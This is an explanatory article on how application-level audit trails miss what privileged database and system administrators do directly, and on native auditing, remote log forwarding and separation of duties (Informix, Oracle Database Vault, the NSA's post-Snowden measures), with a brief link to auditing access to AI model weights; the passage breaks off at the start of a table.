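# Privileged database administrators and the limits of application-level audit trails

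## What does an application's audit trail record, and what does it miss?

An audit trail is a record of who did what in an organisation's computer systems, and when. Most business software writes one. When a payroll clerk changes a salary or a nurse opens a patient's file, the application adds an entry with the person's name, the time and often the old and new values. This application audit trail covers what people do through the application's own screens and interfaces.

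The data is stored below the application, in a database on a server. A database administrator (DBA) runs the database software and usually has rights over all the data in it. System administrators have comparable power over the server. DBAs, system administrators and some support staff are privileged users, meaning that their technical rights exceed those the application grants. They can read or change the data without opening the application, which is called direct access. The application records only what passes through it, so its audit trail can be intact and accurate and still omit what these users did.

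Security engineers have worked on this gap since the 1970s. AI developers now face it too, because their staff may be able to access model weights (the learned numbers that make up an AI model) without using the product that logs user activity.

### The layers beneath the screen

A clerk logs in to the payroll application under her own name. An application administrator, often someone in the payroll department or a support team, sets up her account and decides which events the audit trail will record. The trail can be very detailed. *Audit Trails* (1997), from the US standards agency NIST, lists opening and closing files, reading, editing and deleting individual records or fields, and printing reports. If the data is sensitive enough, the list also includes a "before" and "after" picture of each changed record.

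An application has to log in to the database to fetch or change anything, and it usually does so through a service account, a single database login that serves all its users, rather than as the clerk. *The Challenge of Non-Database Users* describes the usual arrangement, in which the application keeps a pool of open connections under one shared ID, lends one to each active user and reassigns it when that user goes idle, so a few connections can serve many people. The DBA creates the service account, and its password is commonly stored in the application's code or in a configuration file.

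The next layer is the database engine, the software that receives commands, checks the rights of the login that sent them and carries them out. DBAs administer it. The US tax agency described their position bluntly in the IRS's *Relational Database Management Systems (RDBMS) Security Configurations* (2008): they have "full and complete control", over the stored data as well as over the way the database is built. The engine can log connections, commands and changes to people's rights, and it can attach to each the login name, the time, the network address and the program in use. (How far such native auditing can be trusted against the DBAs who configure it is a separate matter.)

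The layer below the database engine is the operating system, which system administrators run. It manages the data files on disk and the working copies of data in memory. According to NIST, a system-level audit trail should record at least each attempt to log on, the ID, the times, and the devices and functions the person used. It may be unable to follow events inside an application. If an administrator has enabled it, the operating system can log that somebody opened or copied a database file, but it treats the file as a single object, so the log will have no entry for an individual salary inside it.

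Backups are the last layer and the easiest to forget. System administrators or a separate storage team usually look after them. Microsoft's *Transparent data encryption (TDE)* warns that somebody who steals drives or backup tapes can restore the database and browse its contents. The thief would do this on another machine, where none of the original logs are running. Encrypting the files and backups helps a good deal here, since a copy is useless without the key. It does much less against a DBA, because the engine decrypts data as it reads it into memory and returns readable results to anyone with sufficient rights to query it.

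### One salary, three people

Payroll is the usual example in this field. Wheatman (2010), in *Ten Database Activities Enterprises Need to Monitor*, a note for clients of the research firm Gartner, pointed out that a DBA could look up colleagues' salaries or change his own. In an invented example, a clerk raises an employee's salary from 52,000 to 58,000 in the payroll application on Monday. On Tuesday, a DBA connects directly to the database and changes the same salary to 64,000. On Wednesday, a system administrator copies the latest backup.

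Suppose also that the organisation is fairly well run. It has turned on database auditing for the salary table and file auditing for the backup folder, and its administrators log in under their own names.

| Event | Application trail | Database log | Server log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk changes the salary on screen | Clerk's name, time, old and new salary | An update by the payroll service account, from the application server | Nothing about the salary |
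| DBA changes the same row by direct access | Nothing | An update under the DBA's login, with time and program | The DBA's login, if the DBA worked on the server itself |
| System administrator copies the backup | Nothing | Nothing | The administrator's login and the copying of one file |

No column is complete. The application trail, which managers and auditors are most likely to look at, contains one of the three events. Less careful settings would leave more gaps in the other two columns.

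The DBA's change does leave a trace, because the trail no longer matches the database. The trail's last entry for this employee gives a new salary of 58,000, while the database now holds 64,000. If the clerk edits the salary again, the "before" value in her new entry will not match the "after" value in her old one. Comparing these values is easy and can establish that something changed outside the application, but it does not show who made the change or why, and someone has to think of doing it.

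If the DBA had only looked at the salary, there would be no discrepancy to find, because a read doesn't change the row. The copied backup shows no discrepancy either, since it matches its original exactly. This is a serious problem for confidential data, where the harm lies in somebody having the information at all. *Auditing Categories*, a textbook chapter on database auditing, describes several common ways of reconstructing events that miss reads. Comparing periodic snapshots reveals only changes to the data. Triggers, small programs inside the database that copy each change into an audit table, do not fire on reads. The transaction log, which the engine keeps so that it can recover after a crash, contains only changes. Reads can't be reconstructed later, so the database's own tracing or an outside monitoring system has to capture them as they happen.

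Organisations don't record everything mainly because of the volume of data this would produce. *Auditing Categories* roughly estimates that a database with 100 tables of 10,000 records, ten changeable values in each record and a million single-value changes a day would produce an audit store more than 35 times its own size within a year from changes alone, if it stored every old and new value. The chapter considers it impractical to record every read and advises recording only reads of fields that are sensitive in combination, such as a name with a driver's licence number, which deliberately leaves all other reads unrecorded.

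### The identity gap

The clerk's row in the table shows a second problem. The database log records her change under the name of the payroll service account, along with every change the other clerks made that day. Oracle's *Enabling and Configuring Proxy Users* notes that inserts, updates and removals all appear to the database to come from a single user. The database handles every command, including direct ones that bypass the application, but for most of them it has only the service account's name and not the individual names that the application has.

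Practitioners have long known that database logs may not identify the end user of an application. In *Connection Pooling*, a reply on a Usenet group for Oracle users, Powell (2005) wrote that there was generally no way to trace a pooled connection to the end user unless the application passed that information along. In 2008 the IRS accepted that such an arrangement might leave it unable to audit individuals at the database level. It required the application to do that auditing instead, and required staff to document the accepted risk and file the document with the security specialist. In *How to Log Actual Application Admin Users in Azure SQL Audit Logs*, a developer using Microsoft's cloud database asked about the same problem, because the audit log showed the account that had authenticated and not the administrator using the application.

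The database log alone may not show an investigator whether an update under the service account was a clerk's work or came from somebody who had obtained the account's password. A matching entry in the application trail would point to the clerk, and a missing one is grounds for suspicion. The network address and program also help. The IRS told its DBAs to restrict the shared account to connections from the application server, and *Auditing Categories* suggests building a baseline of where each login normally connects from, with which program and at what hours, so that a service account connecting from an unfamiliar machine stands out.

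An application can also pass the person's name down to the database, and Oracle's *Preserving User Identity in Multitiered Environments* describes two ways to do it. With client identifiers, the application attaches a value to the session, typically the user's name, and changes it whenever the connection passes to somebody else. With proxy authentication, the application opens a separate session for each user within a shared connection, and the database checks that the application has permission to act for that user. The DBA can then audit what the application does on behalf of a particular person. Either way, the database usually relies on the application to have identified the person correctly, so if the application gets the name wrong, the database log will too. Oracle considers this reliance reasonable, since a second check adds network traffic and the application has to be trusted anyway.

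Auditing with database triggers can capture more changes than auditing within the application, but it doesn't identify the user behind each change unless somebody does extra work. PeopleSoft, a suite used for personnel and payroll, has its own record-based auditing, and Oracle's *Understanding Database Level Auditing* describes triggers as an alternative. The triggers log the user ID behind each change only if an administrator has enabled a setting that makes the ID available to them. Eptura, the maker of Archibus, which manages buildings and office space, recommends triggers because they also catch changes from other programs. Its *Working with Audit Logs (Oracle)* adds that users must log in to the database under their own names, which they don't do when the application connects through a service account.

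### An intact log can still be incomplete

A tamper-evident log can still be incomplete. Tamper evidence means that a later change to a recorded entry can be detected, while completeness means that every event that should be in the log is in it. Vendors often describe logs as tamper-proof, which is easily mistaken for a promise that nothing is missing. Financial auditors have long made a similar distinction. ACCA, the accountancy body, explains that in the international standard ISA 315, "occurrence" means that recorded transactions really took place, and "completeness" means that "all transactions and events that should have been recorded have been recorded."

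An audit trail can pass an integrity check even when entries are missing. *No Decision Without a Record* (Shaw, 2026) describes a small experiment on a system that decides which actions AI agents may take and writes each decision to a hash chain. Each entry carries a fingerprint computed from its own contents and the previous entry's fingerprint, so altering an old entry breaks the links after it. As a control, Shaw set the database to confirm entries before they were safely on disk, then crashed it. Over five runs, seven decisions that the system had already announced disappeared from the record. Every chain still passed verification, because the losses had shortened the chains without breaking any links.

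Shaw's entries existed briefly before they were lost, but the application never recorded the DBA's change to the salary, which makes it a harder case. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof that extends to payroll fairly easily. Suppose there are two possible histories of the same week, one in which the DBA changed the salary and one in which the DBA did nothing, and the application trail is identical in both. An auditor who reads only that trail must reach the same verdict in both, and a verdict of "no unauthorised changes" would be false in the first. Signing the trail doesn't help, because the signatures are identical too. A second record would help if it differed between the two histories and was written by someone the audited party does not control.

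It follows from the proof that one reliable entry showing a change without approval is enough to disprove the claim that every salary change was approved, provided that the record of approvals is complete. To support the claim, an auditor needs evidence that would have exposed any exception. Zhao also insists that a claim state its scope before anyone tests it. This matters here because the payroll application's trail may well list every salary change made on screen, but after Tuesday it does not list every salary change. People who rely on audit trails tend to start with the narrower claim and end up assuming the broader one.

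### Auditors notice, and the US military writes a rule

*A Guide to Understanding Audit in Trusted Systems*, an early US defense manual, called for the ability to audit any action that could give access to sensitive information, in enough detail to trace it to a specific individual. Commercial systems often could not record every such action or trace the ones they did record to an individual, and by the early 2000s outside auditors were raising these problems with their clients.

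In the forum post *DBA Segregation of Duties*, an adviser posting as fimos (2004) described a company where four DBAs, all with the highest level of access, looked after more than 30 databases. The external auditors objected that the DBAs could bypass every manual and application control, change data and remove the evidence. They wanted that access moved to an emergency account owned outside the DBA group. The client thought this "excessive and onerous", and the adviser looked for examples of what other companies did. In another forum post, *Unix and Oracle access audit for SAP*, Patankar (2005) reported that auditors had asked for a log of access to the database underneath SAP, the company's business software, including cases where somebody only viewed a financial document. The administrators were "a little stumped", and the auditors had not suggested how to do it.

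Two posts can't show how common such requests were, and there is little better evidence on how often administrators abused their access. Wheatman thought such abuse was a significant problem in 2010 but relied on anecdotes, because companies were reluctant to admit to cases. In Britain, the question of who could alter branch accounts without the branches' knowledge later became central to the litigation over the Post Office's Horizon system.

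The US Department of Defense has made the auditors' request a standing requirement. Its Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) publishes the *Database Security Requirements Guide* for military systems, which includes the rule *The DBMS must generate audit records for all direct access* (2026). DBMS stands for database management system, and the rule defines direct access as any query, command or call that comes from a source other than the applications the database supports. The stated intent is to capture "all activity from administrative and non-standard sources." Inspectors record a failure to comply as a medium-severity finding. Product-specific guides use the same wording. For instance, STIG Viewer's *SQL Server must generate audit records for all direct access* (2025) applies it to Microsoft's database. A companion rule, DISA's *The DBMS must protect against a user falsely repudiating*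 (2026), requires applications to pass the individual user's identity to the database even when they connect through a shared account.

Under the two rules, the DBA's change in the payroll example would be recorded, and the clerk's change would carry her name. The rules would not cover the system administrator's copy of the backup. That copy contains every salary in the company, but making it involves no query, command or call to the database, so it falls outside DISA's definition of direct access. Only the server's log or the storage system's log could record it. The direct-access rule also leaves the recording to the database software, which DBAs administer.

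## Can a database keep a reliable record of its own administrators?

Native auditing, or logging by the database software itself, can record a DBA's commands in detail, including reads. But the record may be incomplete by the time an investigator needs it, because the DBA often controls the audit settings, the stored entries or both. Database makers acknowledge this in their manuals. Having some auditing that nobody can switch off helps a good deal, as does copying each entry immediately to a machine the DBAs don't run, but neither measure will record an event that the settings left out.

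### How native auditing works

Someone first has to choose which events the database records. Oracle calls a set of these choices an audit policy, and Microsoft calls it an audit specification. The choices can cover a type of command, a particular table or a particular user, and the engine writes an entry whenever a matching command runs.

| Database | What triggers an entry | Where the entry goes | Who can change the settings |
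|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle Database | A command that matches an enabled policy, plus a fixed list of events | A protected table inside the database | Holders of the audit administrator role, including the top account, SYS |
| SQL Server | An event in an enabled specification | A file or a Windows event log | Holders of audit or server-control permissions, including all members of the sysadmin role |
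| PostgreSQL with the pgAudit extension | A type of statement, or use of a table, that a superuser has selected | The server's ordinary log | Superusers |
| MySQL's general query log | Any statement, while the log is on | Often a plain text file | DBAs |

The default settings record less than people might expect. According to Oracle's *Provisioning Audit Policies*, a new Oracle database starts with a policy that covers the use of powerful privileges, such as creating users or dropping other people's tables, but not ordinary reads and updates of a table. The DBA in the payroll example would therefore leave at most a login entry. Databases upgraded from older releases generally lack this policy until somebody enables it. According to Microsoft, a new audit in SQL Server is disabled by default. pgAudit also logs nothing until a superuser configures it to.

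With the right settings, a database can keep a very good record of what its administrators do. PostgreSQL's built-in log shows the statements that users sent, while pgAudit also logs what those statements did. pgAudit's documentation gives the example of a statement that builds a table's name from two fragments. An auditor who searches the built-in log for the full name finds nothing, but pgAudit's entry contains the name.

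A database can also log reads of a single sensitive column. Oracle's *Project Lockdown*, a security guide updated in 2010, sets out a policy that logs lookups of salaries or bonuses and alerts a security officer by email. The policy exempts the payroll application's service account because its constant reads would fill the trail, but this also exempts anyone who has obtained that account's password. Oracle's newer policies can include conditions, so an organisation can log access to sensitive tables that does not come through the application's usual path. Such access comes close to the US Defense Department's definition of direct access.

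### Transaction logs and triggers

Some organisations make do with the transaction log or triggers instead of native auditing. Both do not capture reads and have weaknesses as records of changes.

*Project Lockdown* recommends searching old transaction logs for changes, and calls this a great substitute for auditing because it puts no extra load on the database while people are working. The search uses a lot of processor time and memory, so the guide suggests running it on another server. But these logs were designed mainly to restore data, not to identify people. In one release of Oracle 10g, a bug left the user name blank in the search results. DBAs also manage the log files and decide how long to keep them. Nissan (2025) adds in *MemTraceDB* that some databases allow certain bulk operations to skip the transaction log.

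Besides copying changed rows, triggers can fire when somebody logs in or alters the structure of the database, and send the details straight to another machine, as Rahman (2014) describes in *Auditing Oracle Database*. *Project Lockdown* avoids triggers for auditing because each one runs extra commands in sequence with the user's own, causing a delay it calls "rarely acceptable for production systems." Triggers are also part of the database that the DBA administers. *Auditing Categories* recommends auditing every change to their code, which requires another audit trail.

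### The DBA's control over the record

If the person being audited controls the logging settings or the storage, the record is complete only as long as that person cooperates. Better logging software doesn't change this, because the problem is who holds which permissions.

Microsoft is frank about it. Members of SQL Server's highest role "can tamper with any audit component," and the owners of a database can tamper with its audit specifications. Customers should assume that the specifications are only as trustworthy as the people in those two roles. The pgAudit documentation is just as direct: "It is not possible to reliably audit superusers with pgAudit." Nissan makes the same point about MySQL and PostgreSQL, whose logs are often readable text files that a sufficiently privileged person can edit. (He proposes recovering recent commands from the server's memory instead.)

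Oracle Database used to be in much the same position. *Project Lockdown* warned that a DBA could delete any data, "even the audit trail". In 2014, Rahman found that the database still did not audit commands from SYS and other top-level administrators by default.

Native logs are weakest against a dishonest database administrator, but they are still worth having. They show which administrator made an honest mistake and when, and they can expose an intruder who has not yet gained full rights.

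### Auditing that nobody can switch off

One response is to make some auditing mandatory, as Oracle has long done. *HOWTO Secure and Audit Oracle 10g and 11g* shows entries for database startups and connections by top-level administrators, which those versions wrote to operating-system files or the Windows event log regardless of the audit setting.

The current list is longer and includes every change to an audit policy and every attempt to alter the audit table. Oracle's *Introduction to Auditing* explains that the table accepts only new entries and that nobody can log in as the account that owns it. Any direct attempt to edit or delete an entry fails and is recorded. The approved way to remove old entries is a built-in purge tool, and Oracle's *Administering the Audit Trail* says that the database audits all deletions "without exception." Older versions could hold new entries in memory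 for a while and risk losing them in a crash, but current versions write them to disk immediately.

A DBA with enough rights can still disable a policy or purge the trail, but doing so leaves an entry, which is an improvement on a log that can be erased without a trace. *Auditing Categories* compares recording these actions to watching any maintenance on a security camera, in case somebody turns it to the wall.

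Oracle's auditing still has several gaps. The database always audits direct commands from SYS and similar accounts before it opens for normal use, but after that it audits them only under a separate policy, which is off by default. Oracle's *DBMS_AUDIT_MGMT* strongly recommends restricting the purge tool to audit administrators, but top-level database administrators can also run it by default. Because Oracle advises customers to archive and purge regularly, a purge entry looks routine. Someone outside the DBA team would have to compare it with the approved schedule, and the entry can't be used to restore the purged records.

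Oracle recommends giving the audit roles to security staff instead of DBAs, but the SYS account holds those roles anyway. Oracle sells a separate product, Database Vault, that sets stricter limits on administrators.

PostgreSQL has no equivalent list of mandatory events. pgAudit's documentation suggests restricting access to superuser accounts and having administrators log in with ordinary accounts, then switch to superuser through another extension that logs the change. A managed cloud service can take the audit settings out of the DBA's control. Google Cloud's *Audit for PostgreSQL using pgAudit* explains that in Google's version of PostgreSQL, customers set the system-wide audit options as flags on the cloud service, not inside the database. Whoever administers the cloud account then controls those options, so the arrangement helps only if that person is not also the DBA.

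Mandatory auditing also requires a rule for when the database can't write an entry, for instance because the disk is full. SQL Server can carry on without the entry, refuse the action or shut down. Microsoft's *Create a Server Audit and Server Audit Specification* recommends refusing the action when a complete audit matters more than full access to the database. Oracle Database writes to overflow files first, and auditable transactions fail once those files have filled the disk. A hospital or a bank may reasonably hesitate to let a full log stop its work. Even when SQL Server is set to refuse actions it can't audit, a connection reserved for administrators keeps working while the audit is down. An administrator can also override an audit-related shutdown, though this leaves a message in the server's error log that a monitoring team can watch for.

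### Sending entries to another machine

The other response is to copy each entry to a host the DBA cannot administer as soon as the engine writes it. Purging or editing the local log then no longer destroys the evidence. Immediate copying leaves the DBA very little time to remove an entry first, whereas a nightly transfer would leave most of a day.

Oracle Database can copy audit entries to syslog, the standard logging service on Unix systems. Oracle (2020) argued that this provides a second reliable source, since the database and its users cannot change syslog records and an auditor can compare the two copies. That holds for people who have only database rights, but a system administrator, or a DBA who also has administrator rights on the server, may still be able to alter a syslog file stored there. To protect against them, the copy has to go to another machine with different administrators.

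SQL Server can write audit events to the Windows Security log. Microsoft's *Write SQL Server Audit events to the Security log* recommends this for high-security environments because the other destinations are easier to tamper with. For example, any authenticated user can write to the Windows Application log. A Windows administrator controls the Security log, so using it separates powers only if the administrator and the DBA are different people. SQL Server cannot detect when Windows has stopped recording its events because a company-wide policy has overridden the local setting or the log is full, so the record may have gaps even if the DBA has configured everything correctly.

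The remote copy may also contain less than the original. Oracle sends only key fields to syslog, including the user, session, type of action and table name, but not the text of the command. Suppose the organisation in the payroll example had audited updates to the salary table and forwarded the syslog entries before the DBA purged the local trail. Investigators would know from the log who had updated the table and when, but they would have to compare the database with the application trail to find out whose salary had changed and what the new figure was.

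Forwarding audit records to another host does not capture events that no audit policy covered. Forwarding can also fail, or somebody with sufficient rights can stop it. The receiving team can set an alarm for missing entries, but an idle server is hard to tell from one whose forwarding has stopped unless it sends regular test entries. The organisation must also trust the receiving host's administrators, but this is usually an improvement because hiding a change would now take two people from different teams.

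### What the rules require

Companies do much of their database auditing to comply with two sets of rules. PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires businesses that handle card data to log what administrators do and to protect the logs. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 US law on corporate financial reporting, requires management to assess the company's controls over its financial reporting but does not prescribe a database log. Auditors also test the general IT controls that the accounting systems rely on, such as limits on who can change programs and data.

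The purpose of a rule affects what companies record. *Auditing Categories* associates Sarbanes-Oxley projects with records of changes, because the accounts must be accurate, and privacy laws with records of reads. A company that audits its database only for financial reporting may therefore have a good record of what its DBAs changed but none of what they read. *Project Lockdown* took a stricter view of the law, holding that a role combining administration with access to all the data "goes against the grain of most regulations", including Sarbanes-Oxley, however well the company logs it.

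The US Defense Department is more exact about what to log. Its product guides extend the general rule on direct access, and Oracle supplies ready-made policies to match. Oracle says that to comply, a site must record every command its privileged users issue directly, as well as all users' logins and logouts. Oracle leaves the policy for privileged users' commands off by default, so a default installation does not comply. The guide for SQL Server 2022 (version 1, release 4), which the security company Tenable reproduces in *DISA STIG Microsoft SQL Server 2022 Instance v1r4 MS SQLDB*, requires a record of changes to the objects that control permissions, including failed attempts. According to the guide, without this record "unauthorized changes to the security subsystem could go undetected."

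These particular requirements concern the content of the log. A site could meet all of them and still let its DBAs purge the result.

### What it costs

Auditing administrators adds little load because there are few of them and they issue commands far less often than an application does. Ten DBAs who each ran a command every ten seconds would produce 60 audit records a minute. Oracle says that the effect of auditing privileged users is typically too small to measure. It currently reports a slowdown of about 1% when the database writes a couple of thousand audit records a minute. In its internal tests on a standard order-processing workload, the extra processor load was 2% to 5% at rates above 6,000 records a minute and stayed below 10% at rates up to 36,000.

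Oracle's numbers are rough. In 2020 the company put the 1% point at a few hundred records a second, which is several times higher. Oracle also makes the product. But its numbers would have to be wrong by a very large factor for overhead to be a good reason not to audit DBAs.

Auditing everything the application does uses far more resources. Microsoft warns that SQL Server can generate thousands of audit records a second, enough to overwrite a Windows event log before anyone reads it, and says a 4-gigabyte log isn't unreasonable for a very detailed audit. According to pgAudit's documentation, logging bulk inserts as text can take up many times as much space as the data, and users may notice the delay even in systems with fewer inserts.

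Sampling would reduce the volume of logs but make them unsuitable for a security audit. Microsoft's *Security concept*, an article on audit trails, notes that performance-monitoring tools may log only 20% of commands, and that a malicious command would probably be among the missing 80%. The better way to save money is to log all direct access by administrators and only selected traffic from the application itself.

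Organisations also have to review the audit data. The same article describes systems that accumulate terabytes of it a day, and warns against turning auditing on and then ignoring the data until there is an incident. It recommends continuous automated analysis because many breaches go undetected for months in organisations where nobody is checking.

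## Does dividing administrators' duties close the gap?

Separation of duties means dividing powers so that no one person can both carry out a sensitive act and approve it or control its record. In a database, it can stop DBAs from deciding what is recorded about them, and some products also block their access to the data. It protects much less against whoever runs the server that hosts the database. It also requires enough administrators to share the roles and some inconvenience for them. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had a stronger motive than most organisations to divide its administrators' powers, but auditors still found serious gaps three years after it began doing so.

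### Two keys and an append-only log

The idea of dividing duties is older than computers. If one clerk prepares a payment voucher, another approves it and a third writes the cheque, none of them can easily steal alone.

Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) includes a form of divided duties, called separation of privilege, among eight principles for designing secure systems. A lock that needs two keys is more robust than a single-key lock because different people or organisations can hold the keys. When they do, "no single accident, deception, or breach of trust is sufficient" to compromise the information. The paper's examples are bank safe-deposit boxes and nuclear weapons that fire only if two people give the correct command.

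Two more of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles apply to DBAs. Least privilege gives each user only the rights the job requires, so a DBA with rights over all the data violates it. Complete mediation requires the system to check every access to every object, including during recovery and maintenance, but restoring a backup on another machine avoids those checks. Saltzer and Schroeder also doubted that reliably recording a compromise could replace preventing it. They noted that computer systems rarely took this approach, because a clever attacker could undo both the damage and the stored record of it.

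In their 1987 paper *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney turned office practice into a formal model. They argued that security research had served the military's need for secrecy and neglected businesses, which also need correct records. NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*, from a meeting in October 1987, summarises their policy as separation of duties, well-formed transactions and an audit trail.

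A well-formed transaction changes data only through a program that somebody has certified to keep the data consistent, as double-entry bookkeeping does by matching each debit with a credit. The system keeps a list of who may run which program on which data. The people who certify a program may not run it. Each program must also write enough to an append-only log for someone to reconstruct what it did.

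In the payroll example, the salary screen would be a certified program, and the DBA's direct change would bypass it. The log in Clark and Wilson's model is therefore complete only if the system blocks every route to the data except certified programs. The model also offers less protection against a DBA who only reads salaries, because its main purpose is to keep records correct.

### Informix: dividing control of the record

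Informix, a database now sold by HCL, splits control of auditing among three roles. (The person who runs the database software is called the server administrator. In Informix, "DBA" means somebody who manages access to a single database.)

| Role | Powers | Check on the role |
|---|---|---|
| Server administrator | Configures, maintains and tunes the database server | The security officer can have all this person's actions recorded, and the audit analyst reviews them |
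| Security officer | Chooses which events to record for each user | The audit analyst can have this person's actions recorded |
| Audit analyst | Turns auditing on, decides how the server reacts if it can't write an entry, and reads the trail | The organisation must clear this person to see the data and should audit any handling of the output |

HCL explains that the security officer also needs monitoring, because an unscrupulous one could turn off auditing for a particular user. Every use of the tool that sets the audit rules should therefore be recorded too.

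This split changes who controls the audit record but doesn't restrict access to the data. HCL's guide requires the server administrator to have the right to view all the data on the server, and the audit analyst needs similar rights to interpret entries about sensitive records. At the payroll company, an Informix server administrator could still look up every salary but would no longer decide whether the lookup was recorded.

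The US defence requirements reproduced by STIG Viewer (2012) also give examples of separated duties, such as having different staff administer access control and auditing. Huawei's GaussDB database can divide the work among system, security and audit administrators. System administrators can then no longer create users or view or maintain the audit logs, although Huawei Cloud's *Separation of Duties* notes that the split does not apply to the database's initial user.

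An organisation has to divide these duties deliberately. In a default Informix installation on Unix, a single group holds all three roles, and auditing stays off until somebody configures it. HCL recommends keeping the server administrator and security officer roles separate but does not strictly require it. It also recommends reviewing the audit trail at least daily. Loading the entries into a database table is the convenient way to do this, but HCL calls that method untrusted because users could tamper with the copies.

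### Oracle Database Vault: keeping DBAs out of the data

Oracle went further with Database Vault, announced in 2006, which can block a DBA's query. Oracle's *Project Lockdown* described role separation at the time as "one of the most contentious issues in database security."

Database Vault divides the traditional DBA's powers among three roles. The DBA still handles backups, tuning, storage, and starting and stopping the database. An account manager creates users and resets passwords. A security owner decides who may reach which data. Oracle says the account manager role exists because several large organisations had found DBAs creating unauthorised accounts on live databases.

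The security owner's two main tools are realms and command rules. A realm is a protected zone around anything from one table to an entire application's data, with a list of the accounts that may enter. A command rule sets conditions on a type of command, such as the time of day, the network address or the program in use, and can apply to DBAs too. According to Oracle, security owners cannot see the data inside a realm or give themselves access to it, and nobody can turn off auditing of the changes they make to the controls.

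Suppose the payroll company has put its salary table in a realm, and a DBA with the privilege to read any table tries to look up a colleague's salary.

1. The database checks the DBA's ordinary privileges. The right to read any table is enough, so the query passes. Without Database Vault, the DBA would now see the salary.
2. As Oracle explains, Database Vault makes its decision only after this first check. It determines whether a realm or command rule covers the query, and finds that the salary table is in a realm.
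3. The DBA is not on the realm's list, so the database refuses the query.
4. The DBA receives an error message, which Oracle's *ORA-47410* gives as a "realm violation". If the company audits such violations, the attempt also leaves an entry.

The payroll application's service account can read the same table because it is on the list. To limit the use of a stolen password, Oracle (2015) suggests a command rule that allows the account to connect only from the application's own servers.

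The protection also depends on the type of realm. A regular realm blocks people who rely on broad privileges, such as the right to read any table, but allows access to anyone specifically granted the right to read the salary table. Oracle's *Configuring Realms* explains that a mandatory realm blocks them too, unless the security owner has authorized them. A mandatory realm can also block the account that owns the table.

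This protects confidential data better than logging does, because the DBA never sees the salary. Since release 23ai, managing the audit settings has required a Database Vault authorisation on top of the usual privileges. In earlier releases, according to Oracle, the Database Vault administrator had to write command rules to restrict auditing.

But customers have to create the realms for their own applications. The A-Team, a group of Oracle engineers, points out that SYS, the top account, can still query any application data that no realm protects, even after a customer enables Database Vault.

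### Why DBAs object

DBAs have some good reasons to dislike Database Vault. According to the Oracle A-Team, many companies have scripts, monitoring tools and deployment systems that rely on SYS being able to do almost anything. Some of these stop working once SYS loses powers such as creating users. DBAs find that simple tasks take longer, and they also worry about patching and having to handle many support requests. Customers then either never deploy the product or deploy it poorly, after which it is "quietly disabled later." The engineers cite only their own experience and give no figures, but Oracle has little reason to exaggerate how often customers abandon its product.

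Oracle gives a more reassuring account in a 2019 FAQ, saying that most DBA tasks stay the same and that the controls added less than 2% overhead in tests with its E-Business Suite. Customers can first run Database Vault in a simulation mode, which logs violations without blocking anything. For patching, the security owner gives the DBA a temporary role that does not give access to the protected data. These answers address speed and patching reasonably well, but a company would still have to rewrite years of scripts, although simulation mode should show which ones will fail.

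The engineers recommend a gradual rollout in which the company creates realms around its most sensitive data but initially gives the Database Vault roles back to SYS, so that existing tools keep running. In their tests on Oracle 19c, SYS still could not read data in a realm even with all three roles, but it could change the realm, which would put a dishonest administrator one step away from the data. The engineers therefore consider it essential to audit everything SYS does and to alert the security team to any change to a realm. In later phases, the company moves its DBAs to named accounts and finally takes the roles away from SYS.

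In the first phase, the company adds an obstacle that a DBA can remove and relies on an alert to reveal the removal, so it has not really separated anyone's duties. This is better than nothing, but much of the protection still depends on the log and the people watching it. A company satisfied with the first phase may also never reach the last.

Oracle's documents conflict on whether SYS can use roles granted to it. In the 19c manual, Oracle advises against letting SYS manage accounts and says that SYS cannot use any role it receives. Oracle's engineers tested the same version and found that the roles did change what SYS could do. Customers would be wise to test their own systems, as the engineers recommend.

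### What the split leaves open

The most serious weakness is access through the operating system. Oracle acknowledges that Database Vault does not stop highly privileged users of the server from reading the database files directly, and recommends encrypting the files and restricting access to the server.

System administrators have even more power over Informix, because they enable the role separation and add the accounts for each role. The server's top account can remain a privileged user afterwards, and the account that owns the Informix software can bypass the separation. HCL proposes countering a malicious system administrator by having someone independent review that person's activities in the audit trail. As with other native logs, the audit trail is much more useful for this if its entries go straight to a machine that somebody else runs.

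Adrian Lane, a security analyst, recommends separating system administrators from DBAs as well. In Dark Reading's *Segregating DBA And Admin Duties*, he advises against giving system administrators database logins or running the database under their accounts. He says that every Fortune 1000 company already separates the two jobs, but gives no evidence.

Organisations also need a way past their own controls in an emergency. A badly written rule can lock everyone out of an Oracle database, including the security owner, and somebody then has to disable Database Vault to repair it. If a DBA urgently needs to see protected data, Oracle recommends break-glass access through the realm. The security owner adds the DBA's named account to the realm's access list, turns on full auditing and removes the account when the work is done. Switching off the realm instead would expose the data to every DBA.

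Patching also weakens the separation of duties. In the Oracle A-Team's tests, the patching role let SYS create users again but did not give it access to the protected data. If the security owner forgets to revoke the role after the patch, one of the main benefits of a separate account manager is lost.

Separation of duties also assumes that people in different roles will not collude. Saltzer and Schroeder claimed only that a single breach of trust would not be enough to compromise the protected data. A security owner and a DBA working together can open any realm. Compulsory auditing of the security owner's changes should leave evidence, but a third person has to read it and recognise that a change was improper.

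A small organisation may have only one or two people to share these duties. Oracle accepts that one employee may have to hold several roles and recommends a separate account for each role. Someone who steals one account then gets only some of the employee's privileges. Separate accounts do not stop a dishonest employee, who can log in to each in turn. Giving the audit role to someone outside the team, such as an internal auditor, would help more in that case.

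### Two-person control at the NSA

Administrators with separate roles can still act alone within them. Two-person control is stricter because it requires two authorised people to take part in the same act, as in Saltzer and Schroeder's nuclear example. Each task then takes up two people's time, so few organisations would accept it for routine database work.

The NSA had reason to try dividing administrators' duties. Edward Snowden, a contractor in Hawaii and, according to the security company Sophos, a system administrator, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013. That official count appears in the Department of Defense Inspector General's *NSA Should Take Additional Steps in Its Privileged Access-Related Secure-the-Net Initiatives* (2016), a congressionally ordered review of the agency's response.

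The NSA began that response in June 2013 and eventually listed 40 initiatives under the name Secure-the-Net. emptywheel's *a whole lot of inspector general scrutiny on intelligence community networks* (2016) mentions a new requirement that two people be present for certain functions. The agency's director wanted all 40 finished by June 2015, but that month the NSA told the congressional intelligence committees that it had completed 34.

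Between January and July 2016, the Department of Defense Inspector General examined seven initiatives on privileged access and visited four sites. The auditors judged two initiatives effective, two partly implemented and three ineffective. A redacted version of the report became public in June 2017 after a freedom-of-information request (Government Executive, 2017).

| Initiative | Result | What the auditors found |
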